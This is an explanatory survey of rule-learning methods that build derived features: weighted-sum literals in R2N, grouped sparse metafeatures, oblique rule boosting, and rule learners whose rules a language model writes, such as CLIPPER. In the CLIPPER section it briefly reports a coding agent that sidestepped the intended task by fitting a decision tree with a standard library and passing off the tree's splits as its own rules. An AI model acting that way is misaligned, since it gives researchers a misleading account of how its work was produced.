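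Words carry more meaning by themselves, but their meaning also depends on the words around them. "Bad" counts against a film in one review and in its favour in another that says "not bad". Many text models receive only a list of the words present, and Ramon and colleagues point out that rules extracted from such models show each word out of context. They make the same point about a single card payment or "like", which is hard to interpret without knowing what else the person did. Such a rule can be perfectly faithful to the model without making clear why its condition matters.

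### Where derived features gain nothing

Single-column rules are enough when the true boundary is parallel to the axes. On Fisher's iris data, a table of flower measurements, OC1's trees averaged 3.1 leaves with weighted sums and 3.2 without. When Kusters and colleagues generated data from two single-column rules, BRCG recovered both rules without learned literals.

The wrong derived features can even create a staircase. Suppose the model's condition is x > 0.5, but the rules can test only the sum x + y and the difference x − y. The condition then becomes "sum + difference > 1", which is a sloping boundary again. A derived feature shortens a rule set only when it matches something the model does.

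The number of literals can also be a misleading measure of simplicity. If z is the output of the black box, the rule "if z is yes, then yes" has one literal and a fidelity of 100%. But it explains nothing, because all the complexity is now in the definition of z.

The same thing happens less obviously with weighted sums. "x + y > 1" has two weights and a threshold, so it is far shorter than 25 rules with 50 thresholds in total. But the Flickr model was a logistic regression, so one halfspace literal with 190,991 weights reproduces its answers exactly. Ramon and colleagues treat the model as a black box because it has so many weights. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) suggests a much stricter limit of two features per test, because a person can see the test's boundary in a chart with two features but not with more.

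A fair comparison therefore has to count the definitions as well as the rules. A definition adds the least work for the reader when several rules share it or the reader already knows it. The symptom count for depression meets both conditions, since it appears in both rules and any psychiatrist could work it out from a patient's notes.

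## How can new features be computed from the original ones?

When nobody knows in advance which combination of columns would shorten the rules, an algorithm has to find it. Some algorithms build the new features before learning the rules, and others build both together.

### Constructive induction and predicate invention

The older approach is constructive induction, which *Rerepresenting and Restructuring Domain Theories* defines as redescribing the training examples with new features that combine the original ones. Kramer (2020) traces this and other lines of work back over several decades in *A Brief History of Learning Symbolic Higher-Level Representations from Data*.

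Early programs found their combinations in decision trees. Suppose the correct rule set is "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)". A tree that starts with A needs six tests, because it has to test C and D both where A is false and where A is true but B is false. If "C AND D" is added as a new column, the tree can test it first and needs only three tests. According to *A feature construction framework based on outlier detection and discriminative pattern mining* (2014), much of the early work aimed to remove this kind of repetition. The program Fringe looked for useful combinations near the ends of branches, and its successors looked in the rest of the tree as well. Genetic algorithms later allowed arbitrary combinations, but they were slow because they typically reran the whole learner for each set of candidates.

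Predicate invention is the counterpart for data about relations, such as family trees. It belongs to inductive logic programming, in which programs learn logical rules from examples and background facts. Suppose a program must define "grandparent" and knows only who is whose mother or father. It needs four rules, one for each combination of mother and father. If it first invents a relation between a child and either parent, it needs three rules, two for the new relation and one for "grandparent". For great-great-grandparents, it needs 16 rules without the new relation and three with it. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) uses the grandparent example and traces the technique to work by Muggleton and Buntine in 1988. The program gives the new relation a label such as "inv", so a person still has to work out that it means "parent", which is the same grounding problem as with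 unit 17.

Inventing a relation is hard because a program must decide when to invent one, how many things it should relate and in what order. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) reports that most systems did not try, and that those that did mostly needed templates from the user. One such system, Metagol, learned to drop the first four items of a list by inventing a relation that drops two and applying it twice.

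A system that invents relations still needs a way to choose the numerical thresholds in its rules. *Satisfiability Modulo Theory Meets Inductive Logic Programming* (2025) tested rules such as "A is active if something two links away from A has a score above a threshold". The system failed on all but the simplest task without invented relations. Inventing them let it find the right structure, but its accuracy was poor until a second program fitted the threshold. Newer systems such as *ADVENT* (2026) use a language model to propose the relations and a logic program to check them.

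### Weighted sums in decision trees

A weighted sum is the natural feature to learn from numerical columns. The 1984 version of CART started with a weighted sum and improved it by changing one weight at a time. It stopped when a full round of changes made almost no difference, dropped the columns that contributed little, and kept the result only if it beat the best single-column test. Murthy and colleagues point out that this procedure can get stuck at a poor sum that no single change improves, and that nothing limits how long it runs. Their program, OC1, added random jumps to escape poor sums and a time limit. Another program, SADT, accepted almost any random change at first and became stricter as it went on. This kept it from getting stuck at some poor sums, but it sometimes tried tens of thousands of weighted sums for a single test.

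*Optimizing High-Dimensional Oblique Splits* (2025) studies trees whose tests combine only a few columns. It proves that reaching a certain rate of convergence takes a running time at least proportional to the number of ways to choose the columns that matter. If three columns matter, there are 1,140 ways to choose them from 20 columns and 1.3 million from 200, so the benefit of faster computers is limited.

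These programs also choose each weighted sum by how well it splits the examples at one point in the tree, so they can miss a sum that would work better combined with later tests.

### The relational rule network

Kusters and colleagues' relational rule network (R2N) learns the weighted sums and the rules that use them at the same time. R2N is a three-layer neural network built so that a person can read the trained network as a rule set, which makes the rules the model itself rather than a surrogate for it.

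The first layer contains the literals. Each one computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds an offset b, and passes the result through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

φ = σ((w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b) / τ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The number τ is called the temperature. Suppose the sum plus the offset is 0.1, so the condition barely holds. The literal is then 0.52 at a temperature of 1, 0.73 at 0.1, and above 0.9999 at 0.01. Training starts at a high temperature and multiplies it by 0.995 after each pass through the data. A temperature that began at 1 would fall to 0.0001 after about 1,840 passes, and by then nearly every literal is either 0 or 1.

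The network needs the warm phase because it learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A strict true-or-false test provides no direction, because a tiny change in a weight usually changes none of the answers, whereas it always changes the value of a sigmoid a little.

The second layer joins literals with AND. Each possible rule has a switch w for every literal, which is 1 if the rule includes the literal and 0 if it doesn't. The value of the rule is

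z = 1 − min(Σ w(1 − φ), 1).

Since 1 − φ is 1 when a literal is false, the sum counts the false literals in the rule. If no literal is false, z is 1, and if one is false, z is 0. The "min" keeps z at 0, rather than negative, when two or more are false.

The third layer joins rules with OR. It has a switch for each rule and outputs the largest z among the rules that are switched on, which is 1 if at least one of those rules holds.

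During training, each switch is also a sigmoid, σ(u/τ), where u is an unrestricted number. After training, each rule contains the literals whose u is positive, and the DNF contains the rules whose u is positive.

One of Kusters and colleagues' test problems has five inputs between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is "yes" if

(x₄ < 0.2 AND x₀/x₁ > 0.5) OR (0.5x₃ + 0.2x₁ > 0.5) OR (x₀ < 0.2).

The trained network contained six rules. Three of them included a literal that could never be true, such as one that required a sum of these small inputs to exceed 3,050, so Kusters and colleagues deleted them. The other three were

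(x₄ < 0.2 AND x₀ − 0.6x₁ > −0.1) OR (0.4x₁ + x₃ > 1.0) OR (x₀ < 0.2).

Take the input x₀ = 0.4, x₁ = 0.5, x₃ = 0.7, x₄ = 0.1. The value of x₂ doesn't matter.

| Literal | Calculation | φ |
|---|---|---|
| x₄ < 0.2 | 0.1 < 0.2 | 1 |
| x₀ − 0.6x₁ > −0.1 | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.4x₁ + x₃ > 1.0 | 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 | 0 |
| x₀ < 0.2 | 0.4 is not below 0.2 | 0 |

The first rule has no false literals, so z = 1 − min(0, 1) = 1. The other two rules have one false literal each, so z = 1 − min(1, 1) = 0. The largest of 1, 0 and 0 is 1, so the network outputs "yes". If x₄ were 0.3, the first rule would have one false literal, so all three values of z would be 0 and the output would be "no".

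Kusters and colleagues stress that their sigmoids always give gradient descent a direction, but the network as a whole does not always do so. Once the sum inside the "min" exceeds 1, small changes to that rule's literals have no effect on z, and the "max" sends feedback only to the rule with the largest value. This may be part of why the network, like OC1, needs fresh starts. Kusters and colleagues reset its weights at random every 10,000 passes, 25 times in all, and keep the version with the lowest training loss.

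### Why a ratio counts as a weighted sum

The correct condition in the example contains the ratio x₀/x₁, but the network can learn only weighted sums. If x₁ is positive, multiplying x₀/x₁ > c by x₁ and rearranging gives x₀ − c·x₁ > 0, which is a halfspace literal with weights of 1 and −c.

If x₁ can be negative, the two conditions differ, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. With x₀ = 1, x₁ = −1 and c = 0.5, the ratio is −1 and fails the test, but the weighted sum is 1.5 and passes. The method is therefore safe for incomes and loan amounts, but not for account balances that can be overdrawn.

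For the condition to be a ratio, the sum must also be compared with exactly zero. The learned literal x₀ − 0.6x₁ > −0.1 has an offset, so it isn't a ratio, although Kusters and colleagues present it as x₀/x₁ > 0.59 in their main results. Given the other rules, the literal as printed gives a wrong answer on at most 0.3% of evenly spread inputs.

### What the learned literals gained

Kusters and colleagues generated 10,000 random inputs for each of five problems and trained on 8,000 of them. They compared R2N with RIPPER, BRCG and DR-Net, a neural network that learns rule sets from literals fixed beforehand. The other three methods used literals made by dividing each column into 40 bins. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the number of rules.

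| Correct condition for "yes" | R2N | RIPPER | BRCG | DR-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ > 0.25 OR x₁ < 0.5 | 1.00, 2 | 0.99, 5 | 1.00, 2 | 0.99, 28 |
| x₀/x₁ > 0.5 OR x₄ < 0.25 | 1.00, 2 | 0.99, 22 | 0.98, 6 | 0.99, 39 |
| x₀ + 0.5x₁ > 0.5 OR x₄ < 0.25 | 0.99, 3 | 0.99, 15 | 0.97, 6 | 0.98, 40 |
| (x₀ < 0.2 AND x₁ + x₂ > 0.5) OR (x₄/x₃ > 1 AND x₁ < 0.5) | 0.99, 4 | 0.98, 23 | 0.94, 5 | 0.98, 40 |
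| the three-part condition evaluated above | 0.99, 3 | 0.98, 15 | 0.97, 6 | 0.98, 39 |

RIPPER is almost as accurate as R2N throughout, but it needs 15 to 23 rules whenever a boundary slopes. BRCG keeps its rule sets short but loses accuracy. Both results are expected from the staircase argument.

R2N sometimes produces redundant rules. On the third problem, its first rule includes the condition "x₄ < 0.23" and its last rule is "x₄ < 0.25", so the first rule covers nothing that the last one doesn't, and two rules would have been enough.

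Kusters and colleagues gave R2N's learned literals to RIPPER to find out whether the benefit came from the literals or from the network. On the four problems with sloping boundaries, RIPPER's rule counts fell from 22, 15, 23 and 15 to 3, 2, 5 and 3. The benefit evidently came from the literals, which an ordinary rule learner could use just as well.

These problems were made for halfspace literals, however. Real tables are a harder test, and here the gains are less uniform.

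| Dataset | R2N | RIPPER | BRCG | DR-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic (telescope signals) | 0.86, 6 | 0.82, 27 | 0.84, 22 | 0.84, 18 |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 0.72, 3 | 0.70, 12 | 0.69, 1 | 0.70, 2 |
| Adult (census incomes) | 0.83, 2 | 0.82, 20 | 0.83, 24 | 0.83, 6 |
| House (house prices) | 0.86, 5 | 0.82, 41 | 0.84, 5 | 0.86, 12 |

R2N's clearest success is on Magic. On Adult, it is no more accurate than BRCG or DR-Net, though it uses fewer rules. On HELOC, it is slightly more accurate, but BRCG uses only one rule and DR-Net two, so Kusters and colleagues' claim that R2N's rule sets are shorter than all the others is not true of the number of rules. They took the other methods' results from the paper that introduced DR-Net instead of rerunning the methods, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are hard to interpret.

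The rule counts also leave out the definitions of the weighted sums. The six Magic rules contain about 20 literals, which use at most ten different sums because the network's rules share only ten. Each sum can involve all ten of the dataset's columns, so a reader might have to take in as many as 100 weights, compared with about 162 thresholds in RIPPER's 27 rules. Training penalizes large weights and so removes some of them, but Kusters and colleagues don't report how many remain. The six rules probably do give the reader less to take in, but the difference is smaller than a comparison of 6 with 27 suggests.

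### Grouping thousands of sparse features

R2N is designed for tables with a modest number of numerical columns. In a table with a column for each of 55,814 Facebook pages, ten weighted sums would have more than half a million weights. Ramon and colleagues group the features of such data into metafeatures before extracting rules.

Ramon and colleagues start with a table X that has a row for each user and a column for each page, with a 1 for every page that the user liked. They then use matrix factorization to look for two much smaller tables, L and R, whose product is close to X. L describes each user by k numbers, and R contains numbers for how strongly each page belongs to each of k groups. They mainly use a version in which no entry can be negative, because a negative amount of liking a page would be hard to interpret. Pages that the same people like tend to end up in the same group.

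Here is an invented R for five pages and two groups.

| | Chess | Algebra | Physics | Football | Rugby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Group 2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Next, the method assigns each page to the group where its number is largest. Chess, algebra and physics go to group 1, and football and rugby go to group 2. This loses information but lets a reader see exactly which pages each group contains. For each user, the method then divides the number of likes in each group by the user's total number of likes. Someone who liked chess, algebra, physics and football gets 3/4 = 0.75 for group 1 and 1/4 = 0.25 for group 2.

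A condition such as "more than 30% of likes are in group 1" is also a halfspace literal, by the same step that turned x₀/x₁ into a weighted sum: 0.7 × (likes in group 1) − 0.3 × (other likes) > 0. This literal has a weight for every page, like the Flickr model's logistic regression, but the weights take only two values, so a person can describe them all by naming the group.

Grouping pages also solves the problem of low coverage. Only 0.3% of users like an average page. If likes were independent, about 59% of users would have liked at least one page in a group of 300 such pages. The true share would be lower because likes cluster, but still far above 0.3%.

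Finally, Ramon and colleagues fit a decision tree to the black box's predictions, using the group shares as inputs. The tree is at most five splits deep, so it gives at most 32 rules with at most five literals each. They try between 10 and 1,000 groups and keep the number that gives the highest fidelity on separate validation data.

### Results on nine datasets

The black boxes in the main experiment were logistic regressions with 1,682 to 190,991 features. The table shows the fidelity of the extracted rules on test data.

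| Dataset | What the model predicts | Original features | Metafeatures | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movielens100 | gender, from films | 72.4% | 75.3% | +2.9 |
| Movielens1m | gender, from films | 75.5% | 78.9% | +3.4 |
| Airline | positive tweets | 90.5% | 90.8% | +0.3 |
| Facebook | gender, from likes | 75.1% | 81.7% | +6.7 |
| Yahoomovies | gender, from films | 77.3% | 80.4% | +3.1 |
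| Tafeng | age, from groceries | 68.7% | 69.4% | +0.7 |
| 20news | posts about atheism | 96.4% | 96.1% | −0.3 |
| Libimseti | gender, from dating profiles rated | 77.2% | 94.5% | +17.3 |
| Flickr | pictures with many comments | 63.2% | 83.7% | +20.5 |

Metafeatures gave higher fidelity on eight of the nine datasets. The mean gain across all nine was 6.05 percentage points, and a statistical test found the difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But Flickr and Libimseti account for more than two-thirds of the total gain, and the mean gain over the other seven is 2.4 points.

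On Flickr, metafeatures also raised the F1 score for the pictures that the model expected to be popular, from below 1% to 78%.

Libimseti is a doubtful case. Rules on the original features predicted users' real gender with 94% accuracy, while the black box they were meant to explain was 83% accurate. Ramon and colleagues conclude that a black box is unnecessary for this task. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. For groups formed with a different factorization, Ramon and colleagues reported rules with 99.6% accuracy and 93.1% fidelity. Rules that accurate must disagree with the model nearly every time it is wrong, which is 17% of the time, so their fidelity could be at most about 83%. The general finding does not depend on this dataset, because the difference in fidelity remains statistically significant without it.

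The new features did worse than the original ones only on 20news, where only about 4% of posts belong to the "atheism" topic. A rule that always predicts "no" would match the model about 96% of the time, so fidelity can hardly distinguish good rules from useless ones. The F1 score is more informative here, and it is also higher for the original features (33% versus 28%). Individual words such as "atheist" may be better evidence of the topic than any group of words.

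Ramon and colleagues also measured stability by repeating the extraction on ten resampled versions of the training data and checking how many features the rule sets shared. Metafeatures were more stable than the original features on five datasets and less stable on four, not a significant difference. Metafeatures have an extra source of instability because the groups change with the data. Stability was mostly high with only 10 groups, for example 75% on Movielens1m, and it was 18% on Airline with 700 groups. More groups often raised fidelity up to a point, so a user may have to trade off stability against fidelity.

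Experts can also group the features, and their groups come with names. Ramon and colleagues had expert-made groups for two datasets. On Facebook, 50 groups gave a fidelity of 77.7%, which is better than the original features but worse than the computed groups. On Movielens1m, 18 groups, probably the site's film genres, gave 71.5%. That is 4 points worse than the original features and about what a rule would achieve by giving everyone the more common answer. Genres evidently don't separate viewers the way the model does.

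The computed groups need names. Ramon and colleagues assume that a person can name a group by looking at the features with the largest weights in it, but they did not test this with users.

### Learning features for the rules or before them

The two methods differ mainly in what shapes the features. In R2N, errors in the final answer change the weighted sums, so the network can learn to use x₀ − 0.5x₁ rather than x₀ + x₁ when a rule needs it. Matrix factorization forms groups without using the black box's predictions, and only the number of groups depends on how well the rules work. Two films with similar audiences will therefore probably be in the same group, even if watching one makes the model more likely to predict that a viewer is a man and watching the other makes it more likely to predict a woman. Rules that use the groups then can't distinguish between the films.

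Computing features beforehand also has advantages. The same groups can serve several models, an analyst can inspect and rename them before seeing any rules, and any rule learner can use them.

Other methods fall between these two. *Feature construction using explanations of individual predictions* (2023) builds its features before learning the final rules or trees, but uses explanations of a model's individual predictions to choose which columns to combine, which avoids trying every combination. On artificial data, it picked out the informative groups of columns and ignored the irrelevant ones. In *Explanations Go Linear*, Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025) train a second model that produces a separate linear transformation of the inputs for each case, and fit a single surrogate to the transformed data. This adapts better to individual cases, but the same derived feature can mean different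 things for two applicants.

R2N's approach has spread beyond tables. Kusters and colleagues suggested replacing the weighted sums with larger networks, so that literals could describe properties of a sequence of measurements, such as how much it varies. *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026) similarly trains one network to turn stretches of raw data into symbols while another learns rules about those symbols. Literals become harder to interpret as the networks that compute them become more complicated.

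### Where results stand in 2026

Recent evidence suggests that another way of improving rule sets matters at least as much as learned literals. In *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) compared many rule learners on 42 public datasets, using the F1 score averaged over classes.

| Method | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| CORELS | 65.9 |
| DR-Net | 66.1 |
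| RIPPER | 66.6 |
| RRL, the best earlier neural rule learner | 70.0 |
| Logistic regression | 73.7 |
| FLARE | 77.7 |
| Random forest | 77.8 |
| CatBoost, an ensemble of boosted trees | 78.8 |

The literals in FLARE, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's own method, test single columns, although they can be partly true near a threshold. FLARE differs in that its rules add or subtract points, and it predicts the answer with the most points. Even when the researchers generated the rules at random and learned only the points, FLARE was more accurate than every published neural rule learner they tested, though they did not test R2N.

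Assigning points to rules can replace some derived features. The condition "at least 8 of these 15 statements are true", which took 6,435 rules in DNF, takes only 15 with points. Each rule has one literal and is worth one point, and the pass mark is 8. The weighted sum is now computed over the rules instead of inside the literals. This makes decisions harder to explain, because no single rule decides a case. An applicant can no longer be told "you were refused because of this rule", only how many points each rule contributed. The most accurate version of FLARE averages eight models of 120 rules each, while a version with about 33 rules scores 74.0.

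*Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues, 2026) tests whether halfspace literals still add anything when the rules already use points. It uses points in both cases and changes only the literals. The method adds one rule at a time. Before each addition, it calculates for every training example whether the current score should go up or down, and how urgently. It then looks for a weighted sum that separates the "up" examples from the "down" examples, giving the urgent ones more weight. To find this sum, it uses logistic regression with a penalty that it adjusts until exactly the desired number of columns remains. It allows at most five columns in a rule, counting every use, and tests on held-out data whether each extra column is worth adding.

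Behzadimanesh and colleagues measure complexity by adding up the rules, the literals and the columns used in each literal, so the definitions of new features count too. On 14 datasets, they measured how complex a model had to be to remove a given share of the error from predicting the same value for every case. To remove 25% of that error on Magic, models with halfspace literals needed a complexity of 13, and models with single-column literals needed 29. On Adult, the figures were 7 and 28. But on a dataset of voice recordings, one rule with one single-column literal was enough, for a complexity of 3, while the halfspace method needed 7.

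Halfspace boosting's advantage over single-column boosting grew with the target. Among the five methods compared, halfspace boosting gave the simplest model on seven datasets at the 25% target and single-column boosting on five, with some ties. At the 75% target, halfspace boosting was simplest on six and single-column boosting on one. On a dataset of banknote measurements, single-column rules had a complexity of 3 at the 25% target and 35 at the 75% target, while halfspace rules had a complexity of 5 at both. On six of the 14 datasets, no method reached the 75% target with a complexity of 100 or less.

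When the columns of a US health survey were replaced by their logarithms, the same method combined weight and height into something close to body mass index. The resulting model predicted diabetes about as well as single-column rules did, and it was simpler. Behzadimanesh and colleagues acknowledge that their complexity measure counts what a reader must remember and leaves out the arithmetic. A threshold on a weighted sum of three columns scores only two higher than a threshold on one column, although checking it by hand takes three multiplications and two additions.

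## Can a language model write the features?

The methods described so far look for new features using only the numbers, so R2N would learn the same weighted sums even if every column had a meaningless name. People also use their knowledge of what the columns mean, as a doctor does when dividing weight by the square of height. Large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to write text or code on request, have learned much of this background knowledge. Some researchers ask a language model for features and then train an ordinary learner on them, while others have the language model write whole rules as code.

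### Features for an ordinary learner

*LLM-FE* (Abhyankar, Shojaee and Reddy, 2025) prompts a language model with the column names, a task description and a few sample rows, and asks for short Python programs that compute new columns. The system adds these columns to the table, trains XGBoost (an ensemble of boosted trees) on the result, and measures its accuracy on held-out data. Later prompts include the highest-scoring programs so far for the language model to vary and combine.

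Most of the gains over plain XGBoost were small. On Adult, accuracy rose from 87.3% to 87.4%. It rose much more, from 85.6% to 99.0%, on Balance Scale, where the task is to predict which way a scale tips. The answer depends on weight times distance on each side, so the right derived features reduce the problem to one comparison. A language model isn't necessary for that, since OpenFE, a program that tries a fixed list of transformations, reached 98.6%. The language model had a clearer advantage on positions from the board game Jungle Chess, where accuracy was 86.9% with the original columns, 90.0% with OpenFE and 96.9% with LLM-FE. The final model is still a black box, even when the new features are readable.

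*Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022) introduces Aug-Tree, a decision tree for text that remains readable after training. At each split, the training algorithm finds the single phrase that best separates the examples, as it would for an ordinary tree. It then prompts GPT-3 for 100 similar phrases and drops any that make the split worse on the training data. If the first phrase was "not good", the final condition might be "contains 'not good', 'bad', 'poor' or 'dull'".

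Aug-Tree also groups sparse features, but it groups words with similar meanings, whereas matrix factorization groups words that occur in the same documents. Aug-Tree's groups can therefore include phrases that never occur in the training data. The screening step cannot test these phrases because they don't change the split, so they stay in the rule only because the language model listed them. Single Aug-Trees were sometimes much more accurate than ordinary trees and sometimes only slightly more accurate, while ensembles of Aug-Trees did better on all four text datasets.

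Language models can also write features that test the original columns without deriving new ones. *Large Language Models Can Automatically Engineer Features for Few-Shot Tabular Learning* (Han, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) presents FeatLLM, a method for tables with as few as four labelled examples. FeatLLM prompts a language model for ten conditions per class, in a format that allows only tests on a single column. A linear model then learns a weight for each condition. FeatLLM repeats the whole process 20 times and averages the predictions. With four examples, its average AUC across 11 datasets was 77.9, compared with 65.5 for logistic regression. AUC is the percentage chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

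The language model may not always have kept to the format. One of Han and colleagues' invented tasks is to predict whether a mixture of four solutions has a concentration above 0.5, which depends on a sum of products. FeatLLM got a perfect score on this task from four examples. One-column tests seem unlikely to achieve that, so the language model probably wrote out the mixing formula.

Two tree-based methods also use the original columns. *From Prompts to Trees* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model only descriptions of the columns and prompts it for threshold rules, each with a confidence score. An ordinary algorithm then arranges the rules into a tree, trying the most confident ones first and using a few labelled examples to choose among them. *LLM Meeting Decision Trees on Tabular Data* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model the rules of a random forest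 and prompts it to merge them into one new tree, which doesn't require the column names. The new tree only corrects the forest's predictions, so the combined model is still not a white box.

### CLIPPER: rules written as code

Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, have the language model write the rules themselves. Their program, CLIPPER, modifies SLIPPER, a 1999 rule learner that uses boosting. Boosting builds a model one rule at a time and, after each rule, increases the weight of the examples the model still gets wrong. SLIPPER finds each rule with a search like RIPPER's. CLIPPER asks a language model for each rule instead and keeps almost everything else the same.

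In each round, the harness (the ordinary program that runs the loop) draws a sample of up to 100 training examples, favouring those with more weight. It sends them to the language model with their labels and asks for a Python function, covers(x), that returns "true" for a cluster of examples in the target class. The harness then runs the function on all the training examples, including those outside the sample. It adds up the weights of the covered examples that belong to the target class, which gives p, and of those that do not, which gives q. The rule's own weight is

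α = ½ log((p + ε) / (q + ε)), where ε = 1/(2n)

and n is the number of training examples. The small number ε keeps α finite when q is zero.

To classify a new case, the program adds the α of every rule that covers it to a default score, and predicts the target class if the total is positive. This step doesn't use a language model. The finished classifier is a list of short functions, each with a point value, as in FLARE.

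### One round by hand

Kumar and colleagues published a log of a run on 250 people from the Adult dataset. The weights in the log imply that 60 of them earned more than $50,000 a year and 190 did not. The default score is ½ log((0.24 + 0.002) / (0.76 + 0.002)) = −0.57, so without any rules the model predicts "no" for everyone. Reweighting then gives each high earner a weight of 0.00831 and each other person 0.00264, which makes the two groups' total weights almost equal.

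The language model's first rule covers married people aged 30 or over who have at least a bachelor's degree and work at least 40 hours a week. That includes 17 high earners and 6 others, so

p = 17 × 0.00831 = 0.1413
q = 6 × 0.00264 = 0.0158
α = ½ log(0.1433 / 0.0178) = 1.04.

The harness keeps a rule only if √p − √q is larger than it is for a rule that covers everyone. For this rule, the difference is 0.376 − 0.126 = 0.25, compared with about 0.002, so the harness keeps it. Anyone the rule covers now scores −0.57 + 1.04 = 0.47, so their prediction changes to "yes".

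Finally, the harness multiplies the weights of the 17 correctly covered people by e^−α = 0.35 and those of the 6 wrongly covered people by e^α = 2.83. It then rescales all the weights so they add up to 1.

| Group | People | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| High earners, covered | 17 | 0.0083 | 0.0031 |
| Others, covered | 6 | 0.0026 | 0.0080 |
| High earners, not covered | 43 | 0.0083 | 0.0089 |
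| Others, not covered | 184 | 0.0026 | 0.0028 |

The next sample will therefore favour the 43 high earners whom no rule covers and the 6 people whom the first rule gets wrong.

### On tables, better choices but no new features

Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on eight tables, including Adult, COMPAS and HELOC, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap language model. The averages below are for 1,200 training examples and leave out one table with too few rows.

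| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| SLIPPER, samples of 100 | 23.4% |
| CLIPPER, samples of 100 | 22.5% |
| SLIPPER, all examples | 22.0% |
| CLIPPER with hints | 21.7% |
| 15 boosted single-column tests | 21.7% |

When CLIPPER and SLIPPER work from samples of the same size, CLIPPER's language model writes better rules. But SLIPPER can use all the examples, and when it does, it beats CLIPPER. With "hints", CLIPPER's prompt also includes the best single condition on each column, which SLIPPER's search finds from the full data. CLIPPER then had a lower error than full-data SLIPPER at eight of the nine training sizes, all but the largest (2,000 examples). A much older method that adds up 15 one-column tests, shown in the last row of the table, does just as well.

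None of these results is evidence for derived features. On tables, CLIPPER prompts the language model for literals joined by AND, each testing one column. SLIPPER's rules have the same form. The harness would accept a function that tests a ratio, but the prompt makes the language model less likely to write one. Any advantage must therefore come mostly from choosing better columns and thresholds.

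To find out where the better choices came from, Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of the tables, columns, categories and classes with arbitrary codes such as "a01", leaving the numbers unchanged. With 250 training examples, CLIPPER's average error on all eight tables rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. Full-data SLIPPER, which doesn't use names, had an error of 23.1% at that size. So without the names the language model was slightly worse at finding rules than SLIPPER's search, and its whole advantage seems to have come from the information in the names. The effect of removing the names ranged from 3.3 points worse on a table about drinking water to 2.2 points better on one about college plans.

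Asking for one rule at a time also helps. When the language model wrote a complete classifier at once, the error at 1,200 examples was 24.8%, compared with 22.4% for boosting, which asked for one rule at a time and used the same tools. General-purpose coding agents, which can run their own programs, sometimes avoided the task. OpenAI's Codex agent with the model Sol installed a standard machine-learning library in 10 of 24 runs, and in one of them it fitted a decision tree and copied the tree's splits out as if-then rules. When the researchers forbade this, Sol's average error on the seven larger tables rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. A reader could not tell from the finished rules how the agent had produced them.

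### On text, richer conditions

A language model has more options with text, because it can write regular expressions, which are patterns such as "four digits, a slash, two digits". Kumar and colleagues compared three set-ups on five public datasets of spam and reviews, and on a set of economics abstracts whose labels appeared after the language model's training data ended. These are the errors with 750 training examples.

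| Method | Conditions | Five public datasets | Economics abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIPPER | single words | 26.0% | 8.4% |
| CLIPPER | single words | 16.4% | 9.0% |
| CLIPPER | regular expressions on raw text | 14.8% | 6.9% |

On the public datasets, CLIPPER did much better than SLIPPER even with the same kind of condition, probably because a language model can use background knowledge to list words of praise that a small training set hardly contains. Regular expressions account for only 1.6 points of the 11.2-point gap. SLIPPER is also a weak baseline here, because nearly half of the gap comes from one dataset, YouTube spam, where it got 34% wrong and another tree learner got only 6.6% wrong. On the economics abstracts, the language model's choice of words did not help at this training size, and the whole gain came from the richer conditions.

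One task is to predict which of 55 medical calculators a medical note calls for. A single-word literal can test whether the note mentions creatinine, which doctors measure to check the kidneys, but a regular expression can also read the value and test whether it is high. Richer conditions did not always improve accuracy. With about 3,300 training notes, full-data SLIPPER chose the right calculator 30.9% of the time and CLIPPER 28.5%.

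CLIPPER can also write functions that return a value instead of "true". One converts "platelet count of 233 k/µL" to 233,000, which requires a multiplication that a regular expression can't do. Python functions retrieved values from the notes with an F1 score of 93.7%, compared with 90.8% for regular expressions. The functions are white boxes, but the complete set for one quantity, such as sodium, typically had about 80 lines of code.

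*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) also has a language model write regular expressions, but it revises a whole rule set instead of adding weighted rules. It shows the language model a sample of the rules' mistakes and accepts a revision only if either held-out F1 does not fall or precision improves. One test was to find personal information in court decisions. The first rules had an F1 score of 74.2% on items with a regular format, such as dates and case numbers, but 7.4% on items defined by meaning, such as people and organisations. Revision with held-out checks raised these scores to 83.5% and 44.4%.

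Kumar and colleagues compared the two systems on customers' questions to a bank. With 200 training examples, CLIPPER got 8.0% wrong and RuleChef 39.7%. RuleChef's rules apply to only about half of the questions and are meant to leave the rest to a language model. Kumar and colleagues instead gave those questions the most common label, which put RuleChef at a disadvantage.

### Names that do not match the code

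Features from a language model usually come with a readable name or comment, which the matrix-factorization groups lack. But the language model writes both the name and the code, and nothing guarantees that they match. The comment on CLIPPER's first Adult rule is "High education, married, and consistent work hours". It leaves out the age limit, so someone who read only the comment would also apply the rule to people in their twenties. The language model added the limit after a query showed that the rule would otherwise cover two more low earners.

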